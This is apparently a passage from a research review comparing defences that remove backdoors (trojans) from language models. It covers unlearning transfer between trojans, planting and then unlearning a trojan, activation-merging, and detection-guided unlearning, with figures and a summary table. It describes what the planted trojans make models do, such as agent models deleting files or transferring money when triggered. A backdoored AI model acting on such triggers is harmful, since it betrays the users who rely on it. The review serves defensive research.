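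In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning the link between one trigger and its effect also removes other trojans. They planted eight trojans together in Llama and Qwen models, each triggered by a string of three unusual words. Two trojans switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the text to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

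To unlearn one trojan, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on web text, inserting that trojan's trigger in 1% of the samples and leaving the normal continuation after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trojan or either of the letter-case trojans also stopped the French one. A control run on web text without any triggers left all the trojans working, so clean training can't explain the effect. They report that the unlearning did not harm the models' general performance.

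The two fixed sentences were an exception. When the researchers unlearned other kinds of trojan in Llama-3.1-8B, they still appeared after their triggers almost every time. Hernandez's followups were also fixed text, so this kind of transfer looks least promising for the trojans the filters were tested on.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that unlearning transfers when two trojans need similar changes to the model. They measured how much each unlearning run changed every attention head and MLP on inputs with a given trigger, then compared this profile with the one from unlearning that trigger directly. The closer the two profiles were, the lower the attack success of the untargeted trojan, with average rank correlations of 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models. These correlations probably overstate the evidence, because many of the data points are successive steps of the same training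 run. A model's owner also can't calculate the direct profile for a trigger that nobody has found.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that the models learned to ignore any string of three unusual words. If so, triggers of other forms might not disappear together.

They propose a defence based on this effect, in which the defender plants a trojan and then unlearns it, hoping that this also removes any unknown trojans. Their closest test of this defence used Gaperon-8B, which already had French and German trojans from pre-training. Unlearning a lower-case trojan that they planted later weakened both of the earlier ones.

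### Planting a trojan in order to remove one

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this defence on versions of Qwen3-8B that carry out tasks with tools such as email and online banking. The original trojans, which made the model do things such as delete files or transfer money, worked nearly 100% of the time.

Planting a second trojan alone stopped the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After the researchers also made the model unlearn the second trojan, the original's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In the runs that trained the model only to carry out the user's task, success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points.

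Planting a second trojan did not always remove the first. Sometimes the first trojan's trigger began to set off the second trojan's response instead. When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the original response never survived intact. Attackers can make this defence less effective by planting several trojans at once, in which case adding another stopped only about 36% of them.

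Huang and colleagues call a trojan "erased" when the harmful act stops, which is what Hernandez calls removed. In one version of their unlearning, however, they trained the model to state that it had noticed the planted trigger and then continue without the harmful act. The model almost never carried out the act, but it still recognised the trigger every time.

They also looked inside one model after unlearning, using a method related to the logit lens. The model responded normally to the original trigger, but traces of trigger-related words remained in its middle layers. This is only weak evidence that the trojan could return, because trigger-related words had also appeared before unlearning for an internet address that did not set off the trojan.

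The defence can fail completely. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a version of it on a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search system. Unlearning reduced the planted trojan's success from 100% to 0% on the training examples, but the original trojan persisted.

Lin and colleagues added a step that brings the activations of different trojans closer together. They planted two trojans with the same harmless response, "What can I say", and penalised the model when the two triggers' last-layer activations were far apart. In their case study, the unknown trigger's activations also moved close to those of the planted triggers. They think this happens because the new response overwrites the old one. They then trained the model to give correct answers after the planted triggers.

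The method needs clean training data but no information about the original trojan. In the main tests, on sentiment classification, average attack success fell from 95–99% to 5.88% in Mistral-7B, 2.92% in Llama-3-8B and 4.42% in Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on the task did not fall in any model, and the average score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed between 63% and 64%. However, a wrong sentiment label is much easier to correct than a planted piece of writing, because the training data contains the correct label.

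### Waiting for the trigger to appear

DUP, short for Detection-guided Unlearning for Purification, looks for triggered inputs while the model is in use. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, assume that the owner has the poisoned model and a small set of clean examples with correct labels. The detector gives each input two scores:

- The distance score measures how far the input's activations lie from the clean average, relative to their normal spread, at the three layers that best separate the labels.
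- The transition score measures how strongly a single direction dominates the changes from one layer to the next.

The detector flags an input if a weighted sum of the scores exceeds a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set to flag about 5% of clean inputs. How well the distance score works depends on which layers are used. Across 12 combinations of attack and model, detection was always better with the second half of the layers than with the first.

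The owner then makes a copy of the model and trains a LoRA update on it. The training moves the copy's predictions away from the original model's on flagged inputs and towards the correct labels on clean ones:

**loss = −λ₁ · KL(copy, original on flagged inputs) + λ₂ · error on clean inputs**

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of predictions differ. When Hu and colleagues dropped the second term, they got a real example of Filter A. Attack success fell to zero, but the model became unusable.

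With both terms, attack success on sentiment classification was between 0% and 1.43% in two language models with about 3 billion parameters, and between 0.22% and 5.81% in the older and smaller BERT and BART. Accuracy on clean text was between 83.5% and 92.0%. The published comparison has no figures for undefended models, so it doesn't show how far attack success or accuracy fell. Attack success stayed largely unchanged when the researchers dropped the first term, which suggests that the unlearning caused most of the fall.

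DUP can act on a previously unknown trigger, but only after an attacker has used it and the detector has flagged the input. On average, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs. In BERT, it missed 44% of them when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word.

The unlearning step also suits classification better than text generation. When there are only two labels, training a model away from the attacker's label moves it towards the correct one. A model trained not to write "A great silence lies wildly ahead" could write anything else, including nonsense, and a flagged prompt comes with no correct continuation to train on.

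### Which methods address an unknown trigger

| Method | What the owner must have | Attack success before and after | Ordinary performance | Works if the trigger is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight orthogonalisation (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger and its place in the prompt | 99% to 2–5% | General ability down by less than 1% | No |
| Unlearning one of several trojans (Bouger and colleagues) | One known trigger in the model | From near 100% to near 0% for some untargeted trojans; little change for fixed sentences | No harm reported | Sometimes |
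| Planting and unlearning a trojan (Huang and colleagues) | Training data for the planted trojan | Near 100% to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 points lower in one version | Usually |
| Drawing trojans together (Lin and colleagues) | Clean labelled data | 95–99% to 3–6% | Little change | Yes, mostly in classification |
| Detection and unlearning (DUP) | Clean labelled data and triggered inputs | Not given; 0–6% after | 84–92% accuracy after | Yes, once someone uses it |

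The method of Lin and colleagues and the version that Huang and colleagues tested fit Hernandez's problem best, because neither requires the owner to know the trigger or wait for an attack. Both train the model itself, so there is no separate module to remove. But both require the owner to plant new trojans in a model that may soon be deployed, and the retriever result shows that the original trojan can survive the treatment.

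None of the experiments compared these methods with a low-rank filter. The nearest comparison is with BadActs, a defence that clips unusual activations. Hu and colleagues tested it only on BERT, where it left attack success between 38% and 54%, while DUP lowered it to between 0.2% and 5.8% and had higher accuracy on clean text. Clipping only limits individual activation values that go out of range, so we can infer little from BadActs' weak results about how a low-rank filter would have done.
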